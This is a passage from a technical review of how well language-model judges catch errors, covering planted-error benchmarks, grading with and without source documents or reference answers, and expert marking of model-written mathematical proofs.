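The best results among all 14 judges were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. No judge was best at all three. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, led on reasoning but caught only about half as many tool-use faults as the best judge of tool use.

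Even these figures may overstate how well the judges catch errors. A judge whose scores varied at random would still put the original ahead in up to half of the pairs. The success rate doesn't distinguish ties from cases in which the altered version scored higher, so it can't show how much of a 47.5% result is luck. However, some of the misses seem excusable. Thirty of the report pairs test the quality of expression, and in one of them the only change is "admits" to "admit". A sensible reader might not lower a long report's overall score for that.

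Judges did much better when they graded one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4 went from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained even more. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small fault gets diluted when the judge has to sum up a long text in a few numbers. But a developer who doesn't know where the fault is would need the judge to grade every step, and each extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm. Judges were also better at noticing some faults, such as a report drifting off topic, when they read the whole text.

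Developers also use judges to pick the best of several attempts. The judges picked the original less often from a group with four to seven altered versions than from a pair, especially when comparing full records of the agents' work.

### Scientific papers

The FBI and REFLECT tests measure whether a score falls. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of finding the error. They started with machine learning papers accepted at ICML 2025, a major conference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed a paper's central claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that one of those claims no longer held. This produced 713 altered papers with one planted error each.

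Five models then read the altered papers as PDFs and listed up to ten excerpts that might contain an error, most serious first. A model succeeded if any of its excerpts matched the planted error. GPT-5 did best, succeeding 39.1% of the time, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 at 35.2%. Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19% and 24%.

The order of the excerpts matters because reviewers have limited time. GPT-5's first excerpt matched the planted error in only 9.0% of papers. It returned about 8.5 excerpts per paper, so a reviewer who checked them all would read roughly 22 excerpts for every planted error found. Some of the other excerpts may have pointed to real weaknesses in the papers. The benchmark contains no unaltered papers, so it can't measure how often a model would report an error in a sound one.

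These detection rates are low partly because Xi and colleagues wanted a hard test. They had the model that planted each error judge whether it was too easy and then search for it, and they discarded any error that the model judged too easy or found. Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote, only 632 (7%) survived. The 39.1% is therefore the detection rate for errors that a strong model had already missed once. The rate for all the errors the models wrote would probably be much higher.

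GPT-5 still found 30.9% of its own surviving errors in the final test, partly because that test counted matches more generously than the filter did. The result also suggests that some misses happen by chance, and that a second search can find errors the first one missed.

### Altered olympiad proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors worth a known number of points. Their human-made set, Trojan-Bench(H), has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The team started from correct solutions and used the marking scheme to choose which parts to damage, so that each solution would lose the intended number of points out of 7. Most of the errors are logical gaps, misapplied theorems or basic misconceptions. A few solutions have no error.

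Ospanov and colleagues give a worked example based on Problem 1. It asks for a proof that, for any positive whole numbers k and d, there is some N such that, for every odd n greater than N, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. For instance, if k = 2, d = 1 and n = 5, then n^k is 25 and the base is 10, so the digits are 2 and 5, which are both greater than 1.

The correct solution chooses N = 2^(k−1) × (d + 1) and counts digit positions from the right, starting at 0. It then goes through these steps:

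1. Because n^k < (2n)^k, the number has at most k digits. Only positions 0 to k − 1 need checking.
2. The digit in position i is the whole-number part of n^k / (2n)^i, reduced modulo 2n.
3. This equals the whole-number part of r / 2^i, where r is the remainder when n^(k−i) is divided by 2^(i+1) × n.
4. Both n^(k−i) and 2^(i+1) × n are multiples of n, so r is too. It can't be zero, because n is odd and so n^(k−i) has no factor of 2. Therefore r is at least n.
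5. Since n is greater than 2^(k−1) × (d + 1), and i is at most k − 1, n / 2^i is greater than d + 1. The digit is therefore greater than d.

The altered solution leaves out step 1 and copies the rest almost word for word. It checks positions 0 to k − 1 but never explains why there are no others.

| Part of the proof | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for each digit | 1 | 1 |
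| Rewriting the formula so that it can be bounded | 3 | 3 |
| Bounding it | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing N and finishing | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The marking scheme gives the last point only if the solution proves that n^k has at most k digits, so the altered proof gets a 6. Every remaining statement is true, so a judge that looks only for false statements would give it a 7. The missing fact is also easy to prove, so a judge without the marking scheme could reasonably decide that it doesn't need stating.

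Ospanov and colleagues compare graders using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the gap. A three-point gap is therefore penalized nine times as heavily as a one-point gap. Two experts who independently marked the 48 solutions reached 0.76. None of the 20 models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best result was 0.53.

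The experts' marks differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while the best models' marks differed from the human grade by about 1.4. Most models were too generous. With all the marking materials, GPT-5's marks were about one point too high on average and GPT-4o's about three.

The set is small, with only 48 solutions to six problems, and the team that planted the errors also assigned the grades, which may have made human agreement look higher than it would be among outside graders. I expect a larger set would change the exact figures, but the difference in average error is too large to dismiss.

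### Arguing for every possible grade

The same study proposes a grading method called MABGrader, which needs no further training of the model. The model first writes a case for each possible grade from 0 to 7. Acting as a referee, it then repeatedly picks one of these grades and rates from 1 to 5 how fair the case for it is. To decide which grade to examine next, the method uses a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round it picks the grade with the highest value of

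average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, t is the number of the round, N is how often the referee has already examined that grade, and c sets how much to favour neglected grades. Promising grades therefore get more attention, but the others still get some.

Ospanov and colleagues report that, across four models, MABGrader improved weighted kappa by an average of 26.4% over an earlier grading prompt, ProofGrader, with a majority vote over 16 attempts. The gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B from 0.41 to 0.57, but DeepSeek V4 Flash, the strongest of the four, stayed at 0.66. Most of the benefit seems to come from arguing for each grade and rating the arguments. When the referee rated every grade five times, Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.56, almost the same as with the bandit method. MABGrader requires a reference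 solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade proofs of new theorems that have neither.

### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be harder or easier to catch than real ones. The filtering in FLAWS makes its errors harder. The difference went the other way when Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in the same USAMO problems. Models' agreement with the intended grades was 0.07 higher in weighted kappa on Claude's alterations than on the human ones.

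Results can also differ greatly on proofs with naturally occurring errors. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-27B scored a weighted kappa of 0.36 on altered olympiad solutions but 0.80 on ProofBench, a separate set of proofs marked by experts. The gap doesn't prove that natural errors are easier to catch, because weighted kappa also depends on how widely the grades are spread. The two kinds of error overlap somewhat, since training the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on planted errors raised its ProofBench score from 0.70 to 0.79, though the larger model's score barely changed.

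When a language model plants an error in an answer, it may also make changes unrelated to the answer's quality. If it slightly changes the style, a judge may prefer the original for that reason. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping their edits small and fluent. A judge may also respond differently to errors that it planted itself, so Xi and colleagues left those cases out when they ranked the models. FBI is more exposed to this problem because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, planted the errors and served as the main judge.

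A planted error may also contradict the rest of the text, which was written to fit the correct version. A judge can then find the conflict without understanding the science, whereas a scientist who makes a real mistake will often carry it through the whole paper. FLAWS let the altering model edit several passages to avoid such contradictions, and human checkers saw no obvious inconsistencies in a sample of 118 errors. In the Trojan-Bench example, a judge with the reference solution could similarly find the flaw by comparing two nearly identical texts, which wouldn't work on a student's own proof.

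Some test sets contain planted "errors" that aren't errors. In FBI, 81 altered answers make an unwarranted assumption about what the user wanted. When GPT-4 Turbo compared them with the originals under detailed rules, it preferred the altered answer 65 times and the original twice. In every other category, GPT-4 Turbo almost never preferred the altered answer outright. It may be very poor at detecting these assumptions, or many of the altered answers may have been no worse than the originals.

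In FLAWS, human checkers accepted as valid 90% of the sampled errors planted by Gemini and 97% of those planted by GPT-5. The rejected ones mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. If the sample is representative, about 8% of the 713 errors are invalid. Even if GPT-5 flagged none of these, removing them would raise its detection rate only from 39% to 42%, so invalid errors can't explain most of its misses.

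The original texts can also contain flaws, which may distract a judge from the planted one. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce this risk, but they also cite work in which language models found objective mistakes in published papers.

Because most of the altered texts contain an error, these experiments can't measure a judge's precision in ordinary use. Those that compare the scores of the original and altered texts also count a drop from 9 to 8 as a success, though a user who has only the altered text wouldn't notice it.

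## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

A judge can miss a factual error because it fails to recognise the error, or because nothing in its input reveals it. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the same judge the same text to grade and changing only what accompanies it, such as the source document, the question or a reference answer.

### Why an answer alone is not enough

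The question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote using retrieved passages. Human annotators marked the errors in these answers. The assistant wrongly said it couldn't determine the cost from its passages, and a judge that didn't see the passages missed the error.

Now imagine that the passages had not mentioned costs at all. The assistant could have written exactly the same answer, and it would have been correct. A judge that sees only the answer gets identical input in the two cases, so it has the same probability of flagging both. If that probability is q, then across the two cases

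detection rate − false alarm rate = q − q = 0

balanced accuracy = (q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 0.5

This is chance performance for any value of q. A more suspicious judge has a higher q, which raises both rates equally. Kumar and colleagues connect this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no processing can recover a distinction the input doesn't contain.

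The limit is this strict only when the same answer could be right or wrong depending on the source. Most errors leave some trace, and a judge can also use general knowledge. Because building costs are easy to find, for example, it may infer that the passages probably gave some. But such inferences will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a shop gives refunds for 14 days while most shops give 30. A judge relying on general knowledge would be more likely to mark a chatbot's correct answer of 14 days as wrong than an incorrect answer of 30.

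### Grading with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much the missing source matters. In their main experiments, a judge graded the same text twice with the same prompt, once with the source and once without. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The cleanest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. On 1,100 of these claims, showing the three judges the document raised their balanced accuracies from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Gemini's false alarm rate fell from 43% to 15%, and its detection rate, calculated from its false alarm rate and balanced accuracy, rose from about 58% to 74%.

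Paying for a more expensive judge did little to make up for the missing document. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but was only 0.012 better when neither had the document. Gemini with the document was far better than Opus without it. This fits the argument above, though three judges are too few to show how well every model would do.

On RAGTruth, the researchers measured how closely the text that a judge quoted as wrong overlapped with the text that annotators had marked. When the judges weren't shown the passages, F1 was 0.19 for Gemini and 0.22 for Opus. When they were, it rose to 0.34 for Gemini and 0.48 for Opus. So using the better model, Opus, helped on this task, but mostly when it had the passages.

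Judges that can't see the source can also fail by flagging correct text. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the false sentences without seeing the article, but it also flagged 80% of the true ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the false sentences and 31% of the true ones, so looking only at the false sentences would wrongly suggest that the article made it a worse judge. The prompt listed types of error to look for, and the researchers counted any complaint that Gemini made in three attempts, which probably led to too many flags.

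Such heavy flagging also makes some of the study's detection rates hard to interpret. The study tested 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors. Showing the judge the passages raised detection from 65% to 91% when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the error. No person checked those decisions. When a complaint only had to quote the faulty text to count, detection fell from 95% to 92%, because the judge without the passages had quoted so much text that it covered nearly every error. The LLM-AggreFact result avoids this problem because the judge just labels each claim as supported or unsupported.

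Showing the judge the source helped most with errors that couldn't be found in the graded text alone. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them was. Access to the source raised detection by an average of 21 percentage points when all the evidence was outside the graded text and lowered it by 10 points when all of it was inside. The pattern depends partly on translations from English into German and Russian, where seeing the original sentence lowered detection by 7 and 11 points. The researchers suggest that the original sentence drew the judge's attention towards meaning and away from other faults.

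Judges also can't always use the source when they have it. For summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. Asking the judge to restate the document before grading lowered balanced accuracy to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

### Reference summaries, irrelevant documents and excerpts

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, so they might give the judge that answer instead of a long source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, where each article comes with a human-written summary.

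| What Gemini saw with the graded summary | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary didn't help, and showing it alongside the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a judge may call a true statement unsupported if the reference leaves it out. When Gemini had both texts, it seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

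Giving the judge a reference answer worked well on questions with one correct answer. On a set of paired correct and made-up answers, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question, 0.852 with a supporting passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. The last figure overstates the judge's ability, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference and is easy to pass. But the judge also detected slightly more of the made-up answers with the reference, at 88% against 85%.

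Irrelevant passages did harm when they replaced the right ones. On RAGTruth, Gemini caught 61% of errors with no passages and 76% with passages for a different question, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. It was flagging more text, and some of the extra flags happened to land on errors. With the right passages, it caught 92% and made 7.5 false alarms per sound answer. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right passages lowered detection by only 5 percentage points.

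The judge also did almost as well with short excerpts as with the whole source. For each claim, the researchers selected the three closest source sentences, which made up 11% of the source on average. Gemini caught 90.8% of errors with these excerpts and 92.7% with the whole source, though the excerpts raised false alarms from 3.4 to 3.7 per sound answer. Using excerpts should make long documents cheaper to check, provided the software finds the right sentences. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the other 89% of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

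Including the question can mislead a judge. Gemini flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues think the question led it to recall an answer of its own and reject those that differed. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

### When a system acts on the judge's advice

Some systems send the errors a judge flags back to the model that wrote the text, which then revises it. False alarms do more damage in these systems, because the model may change something that was right.

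Kumar and colleagues tested one round of revision on three tasks: following instructions about format and content, answering factual questions, and solving arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B did the revising on all three tasks, and Qwen3 14B also did it on the instruction task. The researchers measured the results with automatic checks rather than another judge.

| | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
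|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Advice from Gemini without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Advice from Gemini with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Told what an automatic check had found | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, advice from the judge that wasn't shown the source fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the text had already met. Telling the model to revise, without giving it advice, fixed 98 and broke 56. Over repeated rounds on a subset of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

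This was a severe test because the judge saw neither the user's request nor the requirements. In a more realistic version, it saw the request but not the requirements, as when a developer's instructions are hidden from the judge. One round of its advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. On factual questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting passage. The loss there was 4 points, but it was about as large when the model was simply told to revise, so the advice itself may not have caused it.

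The researchers then repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Its advice again lowered all three scores when it was not shown the source, but raised them by 6 to 16 points when it was. Gemini's advice had lowered the arithmetic score even with the source. The source seems necessary for useful advice, but some judges use it much better than others. Both revising models are small, and a stronger model might have ignored more of the bad advice.

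### The predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments. They tested 81 of them. The results met the numerical threshold set in advance for 32 and went in the predicted direction for 50.

Many of the predictions came from cybernetics, the study of how systems such as thermostats keep a quantity within limits. The researchers treated a judge as such a system and tried to use measures of information to predict which individual errors it would miss. These predictions mostly failed. The researchers also predicted that hiding the question would lower balanced accuracy by at least 0.10, but it rose by 0.145.

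The researchers predicted the broader comparisons more accurately. On LLM-AggreFact, they correctly predicted that every judge would score at most 0.65 without the document and at least 0.75 with it. The study is therefore good evidence that judges need the source, but weak evidence for the theory behind many of its predictions. The researchers also recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written.

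### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Without a source document, a judge has to rely on what it knows or can work out. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves.

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers. One is about how a telephone lease affects a company's 2023 accounts. The lease runs for two years from 1 April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 at the end of March 2024 and $9,000 at the end of March 2025. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 of that, so it must also record $4,875 as owed. An answer that reported the $3,000 payment as the year's expense might look reasonable to a judge that didn't know the accounting rule.

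The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers from six models. Three annotators marked each answer, and the researchers discarded the 14% that had no clear verdict. They also used the marks to determine which questions each judge could answer. The table shows how well the judges' verdicts on single answers agreed with the experts', measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

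| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, all five judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Those questions are probably harder, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judges agreed with the experts much more closely on the same questions once they had the expert's answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more closely with a reference than GPT-4o did without one.

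A judge can also write its own reference answer first. This did not help GPT-4o on the questions it got wrong. When it compared pairs of answers to them, its kappa fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own. These judges are old, and current models can answer many more questions, but the same problem can return when people use judges to test new models on questions that are hard for current ones.

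*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested small models as judges on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. When given the answer key, Qwen3 14B accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 17% of correct ones. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so even these fairly low error rates raised the measured success rate to 25.2%. Without the key, neither Qwen3 14B nor the study's 8-billion-parameter model could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

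### Too generous or too harsh

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also graded, these changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it doesn't show how often a reference would typically change a verdict.

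Ratings on a scale show a similar tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single responses without a reference and found that the scores clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this is because most responses look strong in isolation.

Missing evidence mainly makes it harder for a judge to tell sound text from faulty text. Whether the judge then passes too much or flags too much probably depends on other things, including the prompt. This may explain why the finding above seems to conflict with the FRANK result, in which a judge without the article flagged 80% of true sentences. A judge that looks for errors from a list may flag too many, while one that gives an overall rating may flag too few. Changing the prompt can turn one problem into the other without making the judge better at telling sound text from faulty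 text.

### Judges that trust a wrong reference

Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

They then measured how different references affected the five judges' agreement with experts, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer, which experts had verified. This suggests that developers can save time by having experts check a model's answers instead of writing new ones. Kappa was 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question, but only 0.21 with an expert's answer altered to be wrong. The altered references mainly led judges to reject correct answers that didn't match them.

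Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found the same weakness in newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Three people had already marked these answers. The models marked each answer with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a solution the researchers had corrupted, for example by changing its sign or multiplying it by ten.

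The table gives the average marking error as a share of the marks available. For comparison, individual human markers differed from the agreed human mark by 5.1%.

| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
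| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

All five models graded much worse with a false solution than with none. On five multi-mark questions, every model gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct. However, the models were told to compare each answer with the supplied solution, to be strict, and to return a mark immediately without writing out their reasoning. They might have caught more of the false solutions if the prompt had asked them to check the solution first.

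The false solutions affected the ranking of the answers much less than the marks themselves. The rank correlation between the five models' average mark and the human mark was 0.885 with the correct solution and 0.772 with the false one. Someone who checked only the ranking could easily miss how many correct answers had lost their marks.

The correct solution mostly helped with errors that the models had passed. Without it, there were 13 answers to which all five models gave full marks and the human markers gave zero. With it, there were only two. One of the 13 answered a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5 gave 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The textbook's answer of 28 million also includes the air pressing down on the water. (The wording is ambiguous enough that a marker might reasonably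 have accepted the smaller figure.)

When the models saw the solution, the number of correct answers that all five rejected rose from 9 to 12. In one case the textbook answer was 9.4 yards and the models gave no marks for 9.361, which is the more precise value.

Other parts of the study show how much this depends on the task. Three of the models, given no reference, ranked 1,400 scientific plots, some made by students and some by AI, much as people did. Even the human markers barely agreed on which essays were better. Giving the models five example essays with their marks cut their average error from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, but their ranking remained no better than chance. The models seem to have learned what marks people usually give without learning to recognise a good essay.

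### Judges that ignore the reference

The opposite failure also occurs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade against them. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with a randomly chosen person unconnected to football. They counted a judge as right if it accepted answers that matched the supplied reference and rejected those that didn't.

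On science questions with randomly chosen references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges often rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference, apparently because both contradicted facts the judges had learned. When the replacement reference was instead one that a judge itself treated as correct, accuracy barely fell. So the judges could follow the procedure, but tended not to when it conflicted with what they had learned.

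Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is much smaller in some newer models, although they conclude that it affects all the judges and doesn't go away in larger models. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, accuracy fell by 49 points for Qwen3 30B but by 14 for the version that reasons before answering.

Whether ignoring a false reference is a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A judge that rejects an absurd reference may be doing what its user wants. But if the reference contains a fact newer than the judge's training data, such as the name of a new prime minister, a judge that relies on what it learned in training will reject correct answers.

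A judge that always followed its reference would score perfectly in the experiment by Lee and colleagues but badly on the physics study's false solutions. GPT-5's good results in the first and GPT-5.2's poor results on the second may therefore reflect the same tendency to follow the reference.

The same model can ignore some false references and follow others. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B ignored many false references in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, yet both were among the judges in *No Free Labels*, whose agreement with experts fell sharply when a reference was subtly wrong. Whether a judge follows a false reference probably depends on how strongly it favours a different answer. It may have learned a well-known scientific fact firmly in training, but it would have to calculate the force on the bottom of a particular swimming pool. The plausibility of the reference matters too, since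 judges in most of the tests by Lee and colleagues followed a plausible wrong answer more often than a random one.

False references that look plausible are the ones a judge is most likely to follow and a developer is most likely to overlook, which makes errors harder to catch.

### Judges that look facts up

Retrieved facts can also fill gaps in a judge's knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes FactForm, a grader that can use Wikipedia as well as a list of reference answers. A language model writes up to three search queries from the question and summarises the results in a short note. The search never uses the answer under review, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards pages that seem to support that answer. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless it contains a serious factual error, and otherwise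 relies mainly on the note.

The researchers tested FactForm on short factual answers. People had looked up the facts and labelled 384 of these answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared FactForm with judges that saw only the reference answers. FactForm and these judges all gave scores from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average score for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
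| Reference only, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.802 |
| Reference only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.839 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.918 |

FactForm did better because it rejected fewer correct answers. It was no better at catching wrong ones, and the simplest judge rejected more of them. This is probably because the references were often incomplete or out of date. About 30% of the answers that the original dataset marked as incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marked as correct were wrong. Facts from other sources can show that an answer missing from the references is correct. They can also expose a wrong answer that matches a reference, but there were few of those.

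The retrieved facts also account for only part of the improvement. The average of the errors on correct and incorrect answers was 0.112 for the best reference-only judge and 0.077 for FactForm. Without the Wikipedia note, FactForm's average error was 0.087, so most of the gain came from its other features, which include prompting the judge for its own knowledge when the references are inconclusive. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm's average error was no lower than the reference-only judges'.

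Wikipedia is also a much narrower source than the open web, and these were short answers to general-knowledge questions in English. A judge that searches the web could check more recent or specialised claims, but it would have to decide which pages to trust. Feng and colleagues found that even a loosely worded note from Wikipedia could lead their grader to accept a wrong answer, and they warn that a falsehood planted on a retrieved page would end up in the note. A judge that chooses its own searches after reading an answer would lose FactForm's protection against searching for evidence that supports that answer.

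## Expert marking of mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof should contain nearly everything a reader needs to check it, whereas a summary has to be checked against the original article, so missing evidence can't explain most of the errors that judges overlook in proofs. Several research teams have asked mathematicians to mark proofs written by language models, then compared their marks with those of LLM judges. The models made the errors in these proofs themselves, while the errors in Trojan-Bench were planted. In the two largest tests, even the best judges passed more than a quarter of the flawed proofs.

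### Why one bad step matters so much

A false sentence in a travel guide usually doesn't affect the rest of the guide, but later steps in a proof depend on earlier ones. As Ospanov and colleagues point out, a single mistake or omission can therefore void the conclusions that follow. This can happen even when the later steps are valid deductions.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) gives an example from mathematical physics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether two ways of assigning probabilities to random fields are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. They are not, but Gemini answered yes because its proof started from the false claim that one of them is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one. Gemini called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and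 gave no source. The rest of the argument follows correctly from the claim, so a judge that checked only whether each step followed from the last would find nothing wrong.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read eight proofs by one mid-range model and found that each depended on at least one unproved claim. They also built a checker that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a language model whether each phrase hid a gap. All five gaps it reported were real, but it found none in four of the eight proofs. Most of those four contained no such phrase and applied a real result in a setting where it doesn't hold. This sample is too small and narrow to show how common such gaps are, but it shows why a proof's wording is a poor guide to them.

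A judge also has to search the whole argument for errors without knowing where to look, and this may be the hardest part. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-oss-120b's performance on two tasks involving research-level proofs. When the model judged whole proofs, ranking them by how suspicious it found them would have placed a randomly chosen flawed proof above a randomly chosen sound one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to decide whether one specific proposed error was real and serious, the equivalent figure was 90%.

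### University proofs marked by 48 experts

*QEDBENCH* collected 272 problems from textbooks and exams at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, tried to prove each one, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Then 48 experts with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently and a third settled any disagreement.

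The experts scored each proof between 0 and 1, and a proof needed 0.9 to pass. A proof could still get 0.9 if it failed to explain a minor fact, but a small mistake in a calculation or claim lowered its score to 0.75. The pass mark is strict, since a careful reader could repair many of the proofs that score 0.75.

Seven LLM judges marked the same proofs. The published prompt gave each judge a rubric written for the problem, followed by the proof, with an instruction to return only a score. The prompt did not state the problem separately, though the rubric described what a correct proof had to do. The table compares three of the judges with the experts. The false alarm rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other published figures.

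| Marker | Proofs passed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | about 2% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but it passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Llama passed 74.8% of them. DeepSeek-V3 passed more flawed proofs and rejected more sound ones than GPT-5.2 Pro, yet its overall pass rate was the closest to the experts' because the sound proofs it rejected offset many of the flawed ones it passed. A judge's overall pass rate can therefore be nearly correct even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

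### A proof with a missing assumption

One of the graph theory problems concerns plane graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines that don't cross. The dual of a plane graph has one dot for each region that the lines create, including the outside, and one line crossing each original line. If the original graph is in one piece, its dual has as many regions as the original has dots.

This fails for a graph in separate pieces. Two separate triangles have 6 dots, 6 lines and 3 regions: the inside of each triangle and the outside. Their dual has 3 dots and 6 lines. Euler's formula for a plane graph in one piece is

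dots − lines + regions = 2

so the dual has 5 regions, one fewer than the number of dots in the original.

The models had to define the dual of a plane graph. None of the five solutions assumed that the graph was connected, so an expert gave each one 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9, praising the proof's structure and commenting that "the construction is mathematically sound". To catch the error, it had to notice that a condition was missing. The researchers quote Sonnet's comment even though the Claude model in their main experiment was Opus 4.5.

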